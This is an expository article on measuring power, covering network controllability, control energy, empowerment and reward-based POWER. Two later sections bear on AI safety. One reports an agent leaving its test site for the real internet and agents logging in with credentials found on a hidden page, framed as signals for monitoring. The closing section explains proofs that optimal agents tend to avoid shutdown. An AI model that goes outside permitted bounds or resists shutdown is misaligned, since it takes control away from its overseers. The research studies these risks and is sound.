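A person can change a whole organisation by approaching only some of its members, because influence spreads along the links between people. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, calculated the smallest number of nodes that an outsider would have to control directly to control an entire network. The outsider would have to control 97 per cent of the nodes in one network of yeast genes, but only one person in a network of 77 staff at a manufacturing company.

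The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. Centrality scores need only a map of the links, but control theory also needs a model of how each node's state changes over time. From this model, an analyst can work out an actor's reachable set, the states that the actor can bring about from the present one within a given time. (AI researchers also use reachable sets to penalise side effects.)

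### Kalman's rank condition

Suppose Ana influences Ben, Carl and Dana, and Dana also influences Carl. Each person's state is a number, such as how many more hours than usual they spend on a project. Each week, a person's new state is the sum of last week's states of the people who influence them, plus any signal from outside. In symbols:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) lists everyone's states in week t, A contains the strength of each influence, B shows who receives outside signals, and u(t) lists their sizes. The system is linear, so doubling all the signals doubles their effects. Liu and colleagues use continuous time, but the test for control is the same.

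Suppose everyone starts at zero, every influence has a strength of 1, and an outsider sends signals only to Ana. The table shows what a signal of size 1 does to each person's state at the end of the third week.

| Signal sent in | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outsider can produce any combination of these rows by changing the sizes of the signals. The outsider can therefore choose Ana's state and Carl's state separately, but must give Ben and Dana the same state, because both hear only from Ana. Waiting longer does not help, because a signal no longer has any effect after three weeks.

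A system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that a linear system with N nodes is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank N:

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

Each column is the effect of a signal sent at a different time, and the table shows these columns as rows. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the signals can move the system. With signals only to Ana, the rank is 3. A separate signal to Ben would raise it to 4 and make the office controllable.

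The rank can also serve as a score for a single actor. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defines a node's control centrality as the rank for typical link strengths when only that node receives a signal. Ana scores 3 and Dana scores 2. Ben and Carl score 1 each because they can steer only themselves.

### Finding the drivers by matching

Researchers often know which links exist but not how strong they are. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of nonzero link strengths makes it controllable, in which case almost every choice does.

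The exceptions are coincidences, but some are plausible. Suppose Ana influences only Ben and Carl, with equal strength, and they influence each other equally. Ben and Carl always move together, so an outsider who sends signals to Ana cannot separate them. The slightest difference in strength would change this, so the network still counts as structurally controllable. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, warn that such symmetries can occur in networks with equal strengths. They describe a stricter test, strong structural controllability, which requires a network to be controllable for every choice of nonzero strengths.

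Liu and colleagues proved that an analyst can find the smallest set of driver nodes, the nodes that need their own outside signals, from the links alone. For the four-person office, the steps are:

1. List the links: Ana to Ben, Ana to Carl, Ana to Dana, and Dana to Carl.
2. Choose as many links as possible without using the same sender or the same receiver twice. This is called a maximum matching. Here it contains two links, either Ana to Ben and Dana to Carl, or Ana to Dana and Dana to Carl.
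3. Give a separate signal to everyone who is not the receiver of a chosen link. The first matching leaves Ana and Dana, and the second leaves Ana and Ben.
4. Check that a path leads from some signal to everyone else.

The office therefore needs two drivers. In general, a network of N nodes needs N minus the size of the maximum matching, or one driver if the matching covers every node. The method works because each person has only one state to pass on, so they can steer at most one other person independently.

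A driver is not necessarily powerful. Ben is a driver in one of the two solutions even though he influences nobody. He needs his own signal because no one in the office can steer him separately from Dana. The number of drivers measures how hard a network is to control from outside, while control centrality comes closer to measuring a node's power.

### Driver nodes in 37 networks

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 networks, of which the table shows eight.

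| Network | Nodes | Share that must be drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership of US companies | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Staff of a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

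Gene networks tended to need many drivers and social networks few, nearly the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They had thought gene networks would need few because these networks exist to regulate the cell. Dense networks whose nodes have similar numbers of links need few drivers, and sparse networks with a few large hubs need many.

The number of links at each node explains most of the variation in the share of drivers. When the researchers rewired each network at random but kept every node's numbers of incoming and outgoing links, the share usually changed little. But it rose from 4.5 to 27.8 per cent for users of the website Slashdot, and fell from 54 to 20 per cent for the food web of Little Rock Lake.

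In the study, drivers tended not to be hubs. In simulated networks, drivers were much more common among the third of nodes with the fewest links than among the third with the most. In the real networks, the drivers' average number of links was either well below or close to the average for all nodes. The matching method makes this likely, because a hub with a hundred followers can be matched to only one of them, and the other ninety-nine may need signals of their own.

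The finding has limits because most networks have several maximum matchings and therefore several possible sets of drivers. *Structure controllability of complex network based on preferential matching* (2013) looked for sets with many well-connected nodes, and found that in some networks the drivers were mainly nodes of high or medium degree. This depended closely on the direction of the links.

A more serious limit of Liu and colleagues' model is its assumption that a node sends the same message to everyone it influences. A parent company with three subsidiaries can give each one different orders. In the model it cannot, so an outsider would have to control the parent and two of the subsidiaries. This may explain why the figure of 82 per cent for US companies seems to conflict with the concentrated control that Vitali and colleagues found among shareholders.

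*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives each link its own state, so a node can send different messages to different neighbours. Liu and Barabási explain that the drivers are then the nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, plus one node from each separate part of the network where every node has equal numbers of both. In the four-person office, Ana is the only driver. Under this assumption, drivers tend to be hubs with many outgoing links, which seems to describe managers and parent companies better.

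### What happens when nodes have their own dynamics

In the continuous-time model, a node with no link to itself keeps its state unless a signal or another node changes it. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) argues that few real systems behave like this. Proteins degrade, animals die, and a nerve cell without input returns to its normal activity. The paper therefore adds a term −pᵢxᵢ to the equation for each node i, which pulls the node's state back towards zero at its own rate, pᵢ.

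This term has the same mathematical form as a link from each node to itself. These self-links form a matching that covers every node, so one signal is enough to steer any network. The signal may have to go to many nodes at once, because every node that doesn't receive it directly must be downstream of one that does. In the office, sending it to Ana is enough.

For example, suppose Ben keeps 50 per cent of his state from one week to the next, Dana keeps 49 per cent, and Ana and Carl keep nothing. The outsider sends Ana a signal of 100 in the first week and −49 in the second. After two weeks, Ben and Dana are both at 100. A week later, Ben is at 50 − 49 = 1 and Dana is at 49 − 49 = 0. The outsider has separated them by 1, but only by using far larger signals, which also leave Carl at 51.

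Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal can control any network "neither reasonable nor practical", and present it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Liu and Barabási reply that if every node returns to zero at the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no self-links, because adding identical self-links does not change the rank of Kalman's matrix. This is correct, but structural controllability everywhere else ignores coincidences like exactly equal rates, so the objection stands. Whether yeast needs one driver or more than four thousand depends on a modelling choice that we cannot settle from the map of links.

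Control also means less here than in ordinary speech. A system is controllable if inputs can bring it to any chosen state, even if they can't hold it there. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several variables at chosen levels requires at least as many independent inputs as variables. One signal might bring a hundred employees to a hundred different targets for a moment, but it could not keep them all there.

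### The energy needed to reach a state

Cowan and colleagues argue that the useful question is whether a system is almost uncontrollable. A system with two variables shows why. The input moves the first variable, and the first moves the second with strength ε:

x₁(t + 1) = u(t)

x₂(t + 1) = ε x₁(t)

Kalman's matrix has rank 2 for any nonzero ε, so every state is reachable. But moving the second variable by 1 requires an input of 1/ε. Control theorists define the energy of an input as the sum of its squared values, which here is 1/ε². When ε is 0.01, the input must be 100 and the energy is 10,000, compared with 1 for moving the first variable by the same amount. In a social system, "energy" stands for effort or money.

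The controllability Gramian is a matrix that gives the energy needed to reach any target. For T steps it is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᵀ⁻¹B)(Aᵀ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where the superscript T after a matrix or a bracket swaps its rows and columns, and Aᵀ⁻¹ in the last term means A multiplied by itself T − 1 times. The least energy that takes the system from zero to a target x is xᵀW⁻¹x. In the two-variable system, W has 1 and ε² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the energies above.

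Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, compare several scores based on the Gramian:

- **Worst-case energy** is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W. It is the energy needed to reach the most difficult target at a distance of 1 from zero.
- **Average energy** is the trace of W⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of nodes. It averages over targets in random directions.
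- **The determinant** of W rises with the volume of states that one unit of energy can reach.
- **The trace** of W is the easiest of the four to maximise when choosing which nodes to control.

| Strength ε | Rank | Worst-case energy | Average energy | Determinant | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 1 |

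The rank changes only when ε reaches zero, and the trace barely distinguishes a system that is very hard to control from one that is impossible to control. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that the trace gives only a lower limit on the average energy, although *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) describes the two as inversely proportional. When ε is 0.01, that limit is about 2, while the true average is about 5,000. Pasqualetti and colleagues prefer to use the worst-case energy.

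Distant nodes take more energy to control when influence weakens at each step. In one of their examples, nodes form a chain in which each link has strength ½, and only the first node receives a signal. Each extra node multiplies the energy needed to move the last one by four, so a chain of ten requires 262,144 units. They also prove that in stable networks with symmetric links, the worst-case energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes if the number of controlled nodes stays fixed. But Ballotta and colleagues describe a ring with suitably unequal link strengths that one node can control with limited energy, however large the ring becomes.

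Brain regions that pass the same reachability test can differ greatly in how much energy it takes to steer the network from them. *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019) reports that earlier studies found brain networks controllable from any single region, but only with very large energy. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Alizadeh Darbandi and co-authors, which used maps of 90 regions from brain scans and found that the energy varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region chosen. It was lowest for hubs that could reach every other region in at most three links, and much higher for regions in the auditory and visual cortex that needed up to five.

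Hubs therefore seem to be good places to steer from, even though Liu and colleagues found that they are rarely drivers. But adding more hubs was an inefficient way to reduce the energy further, because hubs are densely connected to one another. Controlling a mixture of well-connected and poorly connected regions, about a tenth of the total, took about as little energy as controlling all 90.

Unlike the rank, energy scores have the weakness of depending on the units of measurement. Measuring the second variable in units a hundred times smaller raises ε from 0.01 to 1 and reduces the energy needed to move the variable by one unit from 10,000 to 1. This matters little for a circuit, where every node's state is a voltage. But for an organisation whose nodes have budgets, opinions and working hours, someone has to decide how large a change in one is equivalent to a given change in another. The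 same matrix of effects also appears in the calculation of empowerment, where *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats a limit on energy as the power limit of a noisy communication channel.

### What an actor can force

These calculations assume that nobody resists. An effectivity function, a concept from game theory, instead lists what each group can achieve whatever everyone else does. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the standard definition. Each actor chooses a strategy, and the strategies together determine an outcome. For a group C and a set of outcomes X:

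X belongs to E(C) if C has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X for every possible strategy of the others.

The order of "has a strategy" and "for every strategy" matters. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of two rooms, and Ana wants to meet Ben while he wants to avoid her. If they choose at the same time, neither can force the outcome they want. If Ben sees Ana's choice before choosing, he can make sure they end up in different rooms. An effectivity function therefore depends on what each player knows when choosing, as well as on which actions are available.

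A simple voting game is a special case with only two outcomes, "pass" and "fail". A group can force "pass" exactly when it is a winning group, because its members can all vote yes and the others cannot stop them. The function v(S) from the voting indices is therefore 1 when E(S) contains {pass} and 0 otherwise. A group can force "fail" when the remaining voters are not a winning group.

In the 1958 Council of Ministers, a proposal needed 12 of 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy could together pass a proposal, and France and Belgium could together block one, because the other members had only 11 votes. Neither France nor Luxembourg could pass or block a proposal alone. An analyst can distinguish the two only by looking at what each adds to a group, as the Banzhaf measure does.

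If a group of voters cannot force a proposal through, the others can force it to fail by voting no. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) calls a game "tight" if, for any group of players and any set of outcomes, either the group can force the outcome to be in the set or the other players can keep it out. Games in which people take turns and see every move are tight. The two-room game is not tight when both people choose at the same time.

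Differential games extend the idea to systems that change continuously. The state follows dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where u is the actor's input and d is the opponents'. For a target set K and a deadline T, the controllable set contains every starting state from which the actor has a strategy that brings the state into K by time T, whatever the opponents do.

Suppose Ana can raise a budget by up to 5 units a week, Ben can lower it by up to 3, and Ana wants it to reach 60 within four weeks. She can guarantee a gain of only 2 units a week, so her controllable set is every starting budget of 52 or more. Without Ben, the set would be every starting budget of 40 or more. If Ben could lower the budget by 5 a week, Ana could force it to 60 only if it were already there. A simple voting game has the same structure, with a single round, yes or no as the inputs, and "pass" as the target.

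An opponent can remove the power of an actor whose influence is weak. In the two-variable system with ε = 0.01, if the actor's input is limited to size 1, the actor can move the second variable by at most 0.01 per step. An opponent who sees the first variable and can move the second directly by up to 0.01 can cancel every such move, although the system still passes Kalman's test.

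## Empowerment, from simulated agents to language models

Empowerment treats an actor's actions as messages and measures the most information, in bits, that a sequence of them can carry into what the actor later observes. Unlike a list of reachable states, it reflects how reliably the actor can bring each one about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose goal for simulated animals and robots. They wanted a single quantity to replace more specific ones, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group or the money in a person's bank account, since all of these give the organism more options.

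### The capacity of a channel

Let a stand for a sequence of actions, s for the state that the actor's sensors report afterwards, and p(s | a) for the probability that a leads to s. If the actor chooses each sequence with probability p(a), the information that the result gives about the choice is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

summed over all sequences and results, where p(s) is the overall probability of s. This quantity, the mutual information, depends on how often the actor chooses each sequence. Its highest value over all possible p(a) is the channel capacity, a term from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it is the most information that a noisy line can carry. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings.

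Recall the worker outside an office, who can wait or try a stiff lock that opens 80 per cent of the time. If the worker always waited, or always tried the lock, the result would reveal nothing about the choice. The best mixture lies somewhere in between, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, describe these steps:

1. Give every action the same probability, here ½. The worker then ends up inside 40 per cent of the time.
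2. For each action, calculate d = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], which measures how much its results differ from the overall pattern. It is 0.74 for waiting and 0.48 for trying the lock.
3. Average these values, weighted by the actions' probabilities, to estimate the capacity. The first estimate is 0.61 bits.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2ᵈ and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The probability of trying the lock falls to 0.46.
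5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

The estimate settles at 0.62 bits, with the worker trying the lock 44 per cent of the time. These probabilities are used only in the calculation and do not predict what the worker will do. With time for two attempts, empowerment rises to 0.88 bits. Once inside, the worker has zero empowerment because every action keeps the worker there, even though being inside brings more reward than being outside.

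A simple formula applies when every failure leads to the same default result, and no successful action does. Suppose Ana requests one of n rooms. With probability p she gets it, and otherwise the booking system sends her to the lobby. Anyone who finds her in a room knows what she requested, while anyone who finds her in the lobby learns nothing about it. The uncertainty about her request is greatest, at log₂ n bits, when she is equally likely to request any room. The result removes all of this uncertainty with probability p and none of it otherwise, so

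empowerment = p × log₂ n

Ana has 0.8 bits of empowerment with two rooms and a success rate of 80 per cent. The worker at the lock has only 0.62 bits, because a failed attempt looks the same as waiting.

Under this formula, having more options can also make up for lower reliability. Ana has one bit of empowerment if she can choose between two rooms with certainty, among four with a 50 per cent success rate, or among 16 with a 25 per cent success rate. These positions are equally good for sending messages, but if she needs a particular room that is available in all three, she is better off in the first, where she is certain to reach it.

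### An agent on a grid

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the actor can tell apart. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion article by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates this with an agent on a grid. At each step the agent can stay still or move one cell in any of four directions, and its sensor reports its position. The table compares an agent in the open with one in a corner, where walls block two of the directions.

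| Steps | Action sequences | Cells reachable in the open | Empowerment in the open | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 10 | 3.32 bits |

After n steps, the agent can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells if it starts in the open, or (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 if it starts in a corner. The number of action sequences grows much faster, but most sequences end in a cell that others also reach. When n is large, the agent in the corner can reach about a quarter as many cells, so its empowerment is about two bits lower.

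An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensor detects. With five steps, an agent in the open has 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can see and push, it has up to 7.79 bits, because it can reach different combinations of its own position and the box's. If its sensor does not detect the box, it has 5.93 bits everywhere, although it can still push the box. Leaving out effects the agent can't sense is reasonable for a robot that has to choose actions using its own sensors, but not for judging an actor's effect on others. If a factory polluted a river without monitoring it, the factory's empowerment would not include its effect on the river. An outside analyst can avoid this problem by choosing which results to record, but the score then depends on that choice.

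Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with five steps can reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on where it starts. Cells with high empowerment over ten steps tend to be close to all the others, so they also have high closeness centrality. Salge and colleagues point out that this link can fail if something important lies just beyond the agent's horizon. With 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from any starting point, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

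The 2005 definition also assumes that the actor chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far, and which counts the whole path instead of only the final state. This version is never lower than the original measure, and like the original, it can be high for influence that serves none of a person's goals.

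### Linear systems with noise

If an actor can set a variable to any real number and read it back exactly, the channel has infinite capacity, because a single number can have unlimited digits. Capacity is finite only if there is noise and the actor's inputs have limited power. For one variable, suppose an input a produces g × a plus random noise with variance 1, and the average of a² is at most P. The capacity is then ½ log₂(1 + g²P) bits.

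With several variables, a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the system into independent directions with gains g₁, g₂ and so on. The actor divides the available power among them to get

empowerment = the maximum of Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² Pᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to P

Salge and colleagues omit the squares on the gains, probably by mistake. The squared gains are the eigenvalues of the controllability Gramian, the matrix used to compute the energy scores.

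The best division of power follows a rule called water-filling. If an amount of water P is poured into a tank whose floor has height 1/gᵢ² in each direction, the depth of the water there is the power that direction receives. Directions in which the actor has a strong effect fill first, and very weak ones may receive no power.

The two-variable system from the discussion of control energy shows the effect. The input moves the first variable directly, and the first moves the second with strength ε. The table gives the empowerment over two steps when P is 100 and the noise in each variable has variance 1.

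| Strength ε | Kalman rank | Power for first variable | Power for second variable | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 5.67 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 4.71 bits |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 3.33 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 3.33 bits |

Kalman's test gives the same answer for every nonzero ε, while empowerment falls as the second variable becomes harder to move. That makes empowerment a clear improvement on a list of reachable states. But when ε is 0.01, the second variable adds nothing to empowerment until the power P exceeds 9,999, because applying power to the first variable increases empowerment more. If the second variable is the one that matters, worst-case energy is a more useful measure.

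Unlike the energy scores, empowerment does not depend on the units of measurement, because a change of units rescales the noise as much as the actor's effect. But the analyst needs to know how much noise there is, which is realistic for an electrical circuit but less so for an organisation.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, extended the calculation to continuous time. They found that in stable systems with perfect sensors, empowerment approaches a finite limit as the time available grows, because the effects of old inputs fade. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, calculated empowerment in nonlinear systems by assuming that the actor can make only small inputs. They worked out how the system would move without those inputs, then treated the inputs'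 effects as linear changes to that path.

In one simulation, a pendulum started out hanging straight down, with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller looked half a second ahead and always chose the action that most increased empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then balanced it there, without any reward for doing so. Near the top, a small push can send the pendulum towards very different positions, so the motor has more influence. Random disturbances also have larger effects there, so high empowerment can be precarious.

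### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a complete table of actions and their results, which is impossible to write for an AI system that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) developed EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what such a system does. They first released it in September 2025.

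EELMA measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's action and a randomly chosen later state under the agent's actual policy. Channel capacity instead uses the mixture of actions that maximizes this information. If the worker always tries the lock, effective empowerment is zero, because the action is never in doubt, while the capacity is still 0.62 bits. An AI system that always pursued the same goal in the same way could likewise score near zero while having a large effect on the world. The agents in the study had varied tasks, which gave them reasons to act differently in the same state, so their scores depend partly on the tasks they received.

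The estimator works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar numbers.
2. A neural network learns to pick out the observation that really came later from among observations taken from other records. It learns to do this both with and without information about the agent's action.
3. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action helps to predict the future. If knowing the action raises the probability of a later state from ¼ to ½, it contributes one bit. The average over many examples is the agent's effective empowerment.

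Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. In these games, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting. When they described the same states in varied wording, counting failed because it treated each wording as a separate state. On the grid, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

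Several changes raised the scores in these games:

- **Written reasoning before acting** had the largest effect. Without it, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Memory** of the previous three steps raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.
- **Model size** helped in the Qwen2.5 family of models, but not clearly in Gemma-3 or Llama 3.2.

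Adding boxes or disks made the agents fall further below the maximum calculated by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. This gap is useful because it distinguishes what a situation allows from what an agent does with it.

### Correlation with success on real tasks

Song and colleagues expected agents with higher effective empowerment to be more capable in general. They tested this on WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success the longer it takes. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between discounted reward and effective empowerment was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that the agents could already navigate the shop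 well and that their reasoning about prices limited their performance.

The results look weaker when success alone counts, as in these figures from the WebArena version of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment of the three. The study covered only four models on WebArena, all of them now old. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, empowerment had a correlation of just 0.39 with discounted reward. Simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16.

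The score can be high for reasons other than capability. Qwen2.5 had high effective empowerment on Reddit partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a separate test of customer service for a shop, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they received raised their scores although they had achieved nothing. For someone monitoring AI systems, Qwen2.5's high score would be a useful warning that the model had gone somewhere it was not supposed to go, but the small models' scores would be a false alarm.

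Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could flag an agent that gains access to new resources. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.09. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information cannot.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username is useless without the password.

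This is promising for monitoring because nobody had to label logging in as important for EELMA. But comparing valid and invalid logins does not show how often harmless actions score just as highly, and a practical alarm would depend on that rate. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that having many options is not always an advantage. In a salary negotiation, one strong job offer is worth more than several poor ones. Their measure also does not include influence over other people's beliefs and decisions.

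### Several actors at once

The single-actor calculation treats everything outside the actor's control as noise with known properties. This does not work directly when several actors affect one another, because the noise Ana faces depends on what Ben does, and Ben's best mixture of actions depends on what Ana does.

Shah and colleagues published a solution in April 2026 that models the actors as radio transmitters that interfere with one another. Each actor sends a signal to their own future state, and the other actors' actions add noise to it. The calculation starts with a guess about how each actor divides their power between directions. It then applies water-filling to one actor at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no actor can gain by changing their allocation. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and each actor's empowerment is the capacity that remains after interference.

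For example, suppose Ana controls one variable with a gain of 1, a signal power of 100 and noise of 1. Alone, she has 3.33 bits of empowerment. If Ben has the same signal power and affects her variable a tenth as strongly as she does, she has 2.84 bits. If he affects it as strongly as she does, she has 0.50 bits. The model treats Ben's actions as random from Ana's point of view, so it doesn't represent him as helping or opposing her.

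Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each pendulum had its own motor and acted to increase its own empowerment, measured by its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually reached the top and held the other down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. The researchers then made one pendulum act to increase the other's empowerment. The other could then reach the top even with a motor too weak to get it there when each acted to increase its own empowerment.

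They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they all ended up moving the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent acted to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, when the other agents all acted to increase one leader's empowerment, they moved together and the leader moved against them.

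None of these agents had a goal of dominating or helping the group, so pursuing empowerment alone can produce such patterns. But the patterns depend on what the agents observe. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction.

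*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an earlier study of several agents, found that an agent's empowerment also falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore kept away from others and avoided collisions. Similarly, a person can lose empowerment when a colleague becomes less predictable, even if the colleague has gained no new abilities.

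## Attainable reward as a measure of power

One measure from reinforcement learning defines an actor's power as the reward it could get from its present position, averaged over many goals it might have. Empowerment, by contrast, gives ten useful options the same score as ten useless ones. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) names the reward-based measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. The paper uses it to prove that, under certain conditions, most goals give an ideal agent a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown.

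### The average best reward

In a Markov decision process, a reward function R assigns a reward to each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get starting from state s. Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal, and average over a distribution D of such functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

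Here γ is the discount factor. A reward of 1 at every future step is worth γ + γ² + … = γ / (1 − γ) in total, so the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. Otherwise, the score would grow without limit as γ approached 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next.

Suppose Ana can move to any of k rooms and must then stay there. The reward for each room is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Ana picks the best room, so her POWER is the average value of the highest of k such numbers. The chance that all of them fall below x is xᵏ, which gives

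POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k / (k + 1)

| Rooms Ana can choose | POWER | Gain from one more room | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.58 bits |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 3.17 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 6.63 bits |

Each extra room adds less than the last, because it is less likely to be better than all the others. Empowerment also rises more slowly as options are added, but it has no upper limit.

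With only one room, Ana has no choice and still scores 0.5. Adding 1 to every reward would also add 1 to every score. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean 1.8 times as much power as a score of 0.5. Subtracting what an actor would get without any choice would help separate control from luck.

POWER can also rank positions differently from the actor's real goal. The worker with the stiff lock was better off inside the office than outside. But if the rewards for the two places are random and γ is 0.9, the worker has a POWER of 0.66 outside and 0.5 inside, because a worker who is outside can still choose either place and one who is inside has to stay.

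### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose a robot can either shut itself down permanently or keep running and settle in room A or room B. It maximizes only its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and continuing to run is best in four.

Turner and colleagues' general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards for shutdown and room A makes carrying on best. Different assignments remain different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments make carrying on best as make shutdown best. The exchange does not always turn an assignment that makes carrying on best into one that makes shutdown best, because if room B has the highest reward, carrying on remains best.

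To extend this to larger networks of states, they describe each option by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. One set of options contains a copy of another if exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. The main theorems are:

- **States with more options have more POWER.** If the options from state s contain a copy of those from state t, then s has at least as much POWER as t for most reward distributions. This holds for every discount factor.
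- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If the options after action a contain a copy of those after action b, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward distributions. The agent must have no other way to reach the states that follow a and b.
- **Patient agents tend to end up where there are more places to stay.** If only the long-run average reward matters, the copy has to match only the cycles of states in which the agent could end up. The two sets of cycles being compared must not share states with any others.

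Here, "most" means that among all the versions of any distribution made by reassigning its rewards among the states, at least as many support the claim as oppose it.

The first two theorems require a symmetry in the environment that is hard to satisfy, because the intermediate states must match as well as the final ones. The third applies more widely and implies that a patient agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state, so it tends to avoid shutdown, a state it can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

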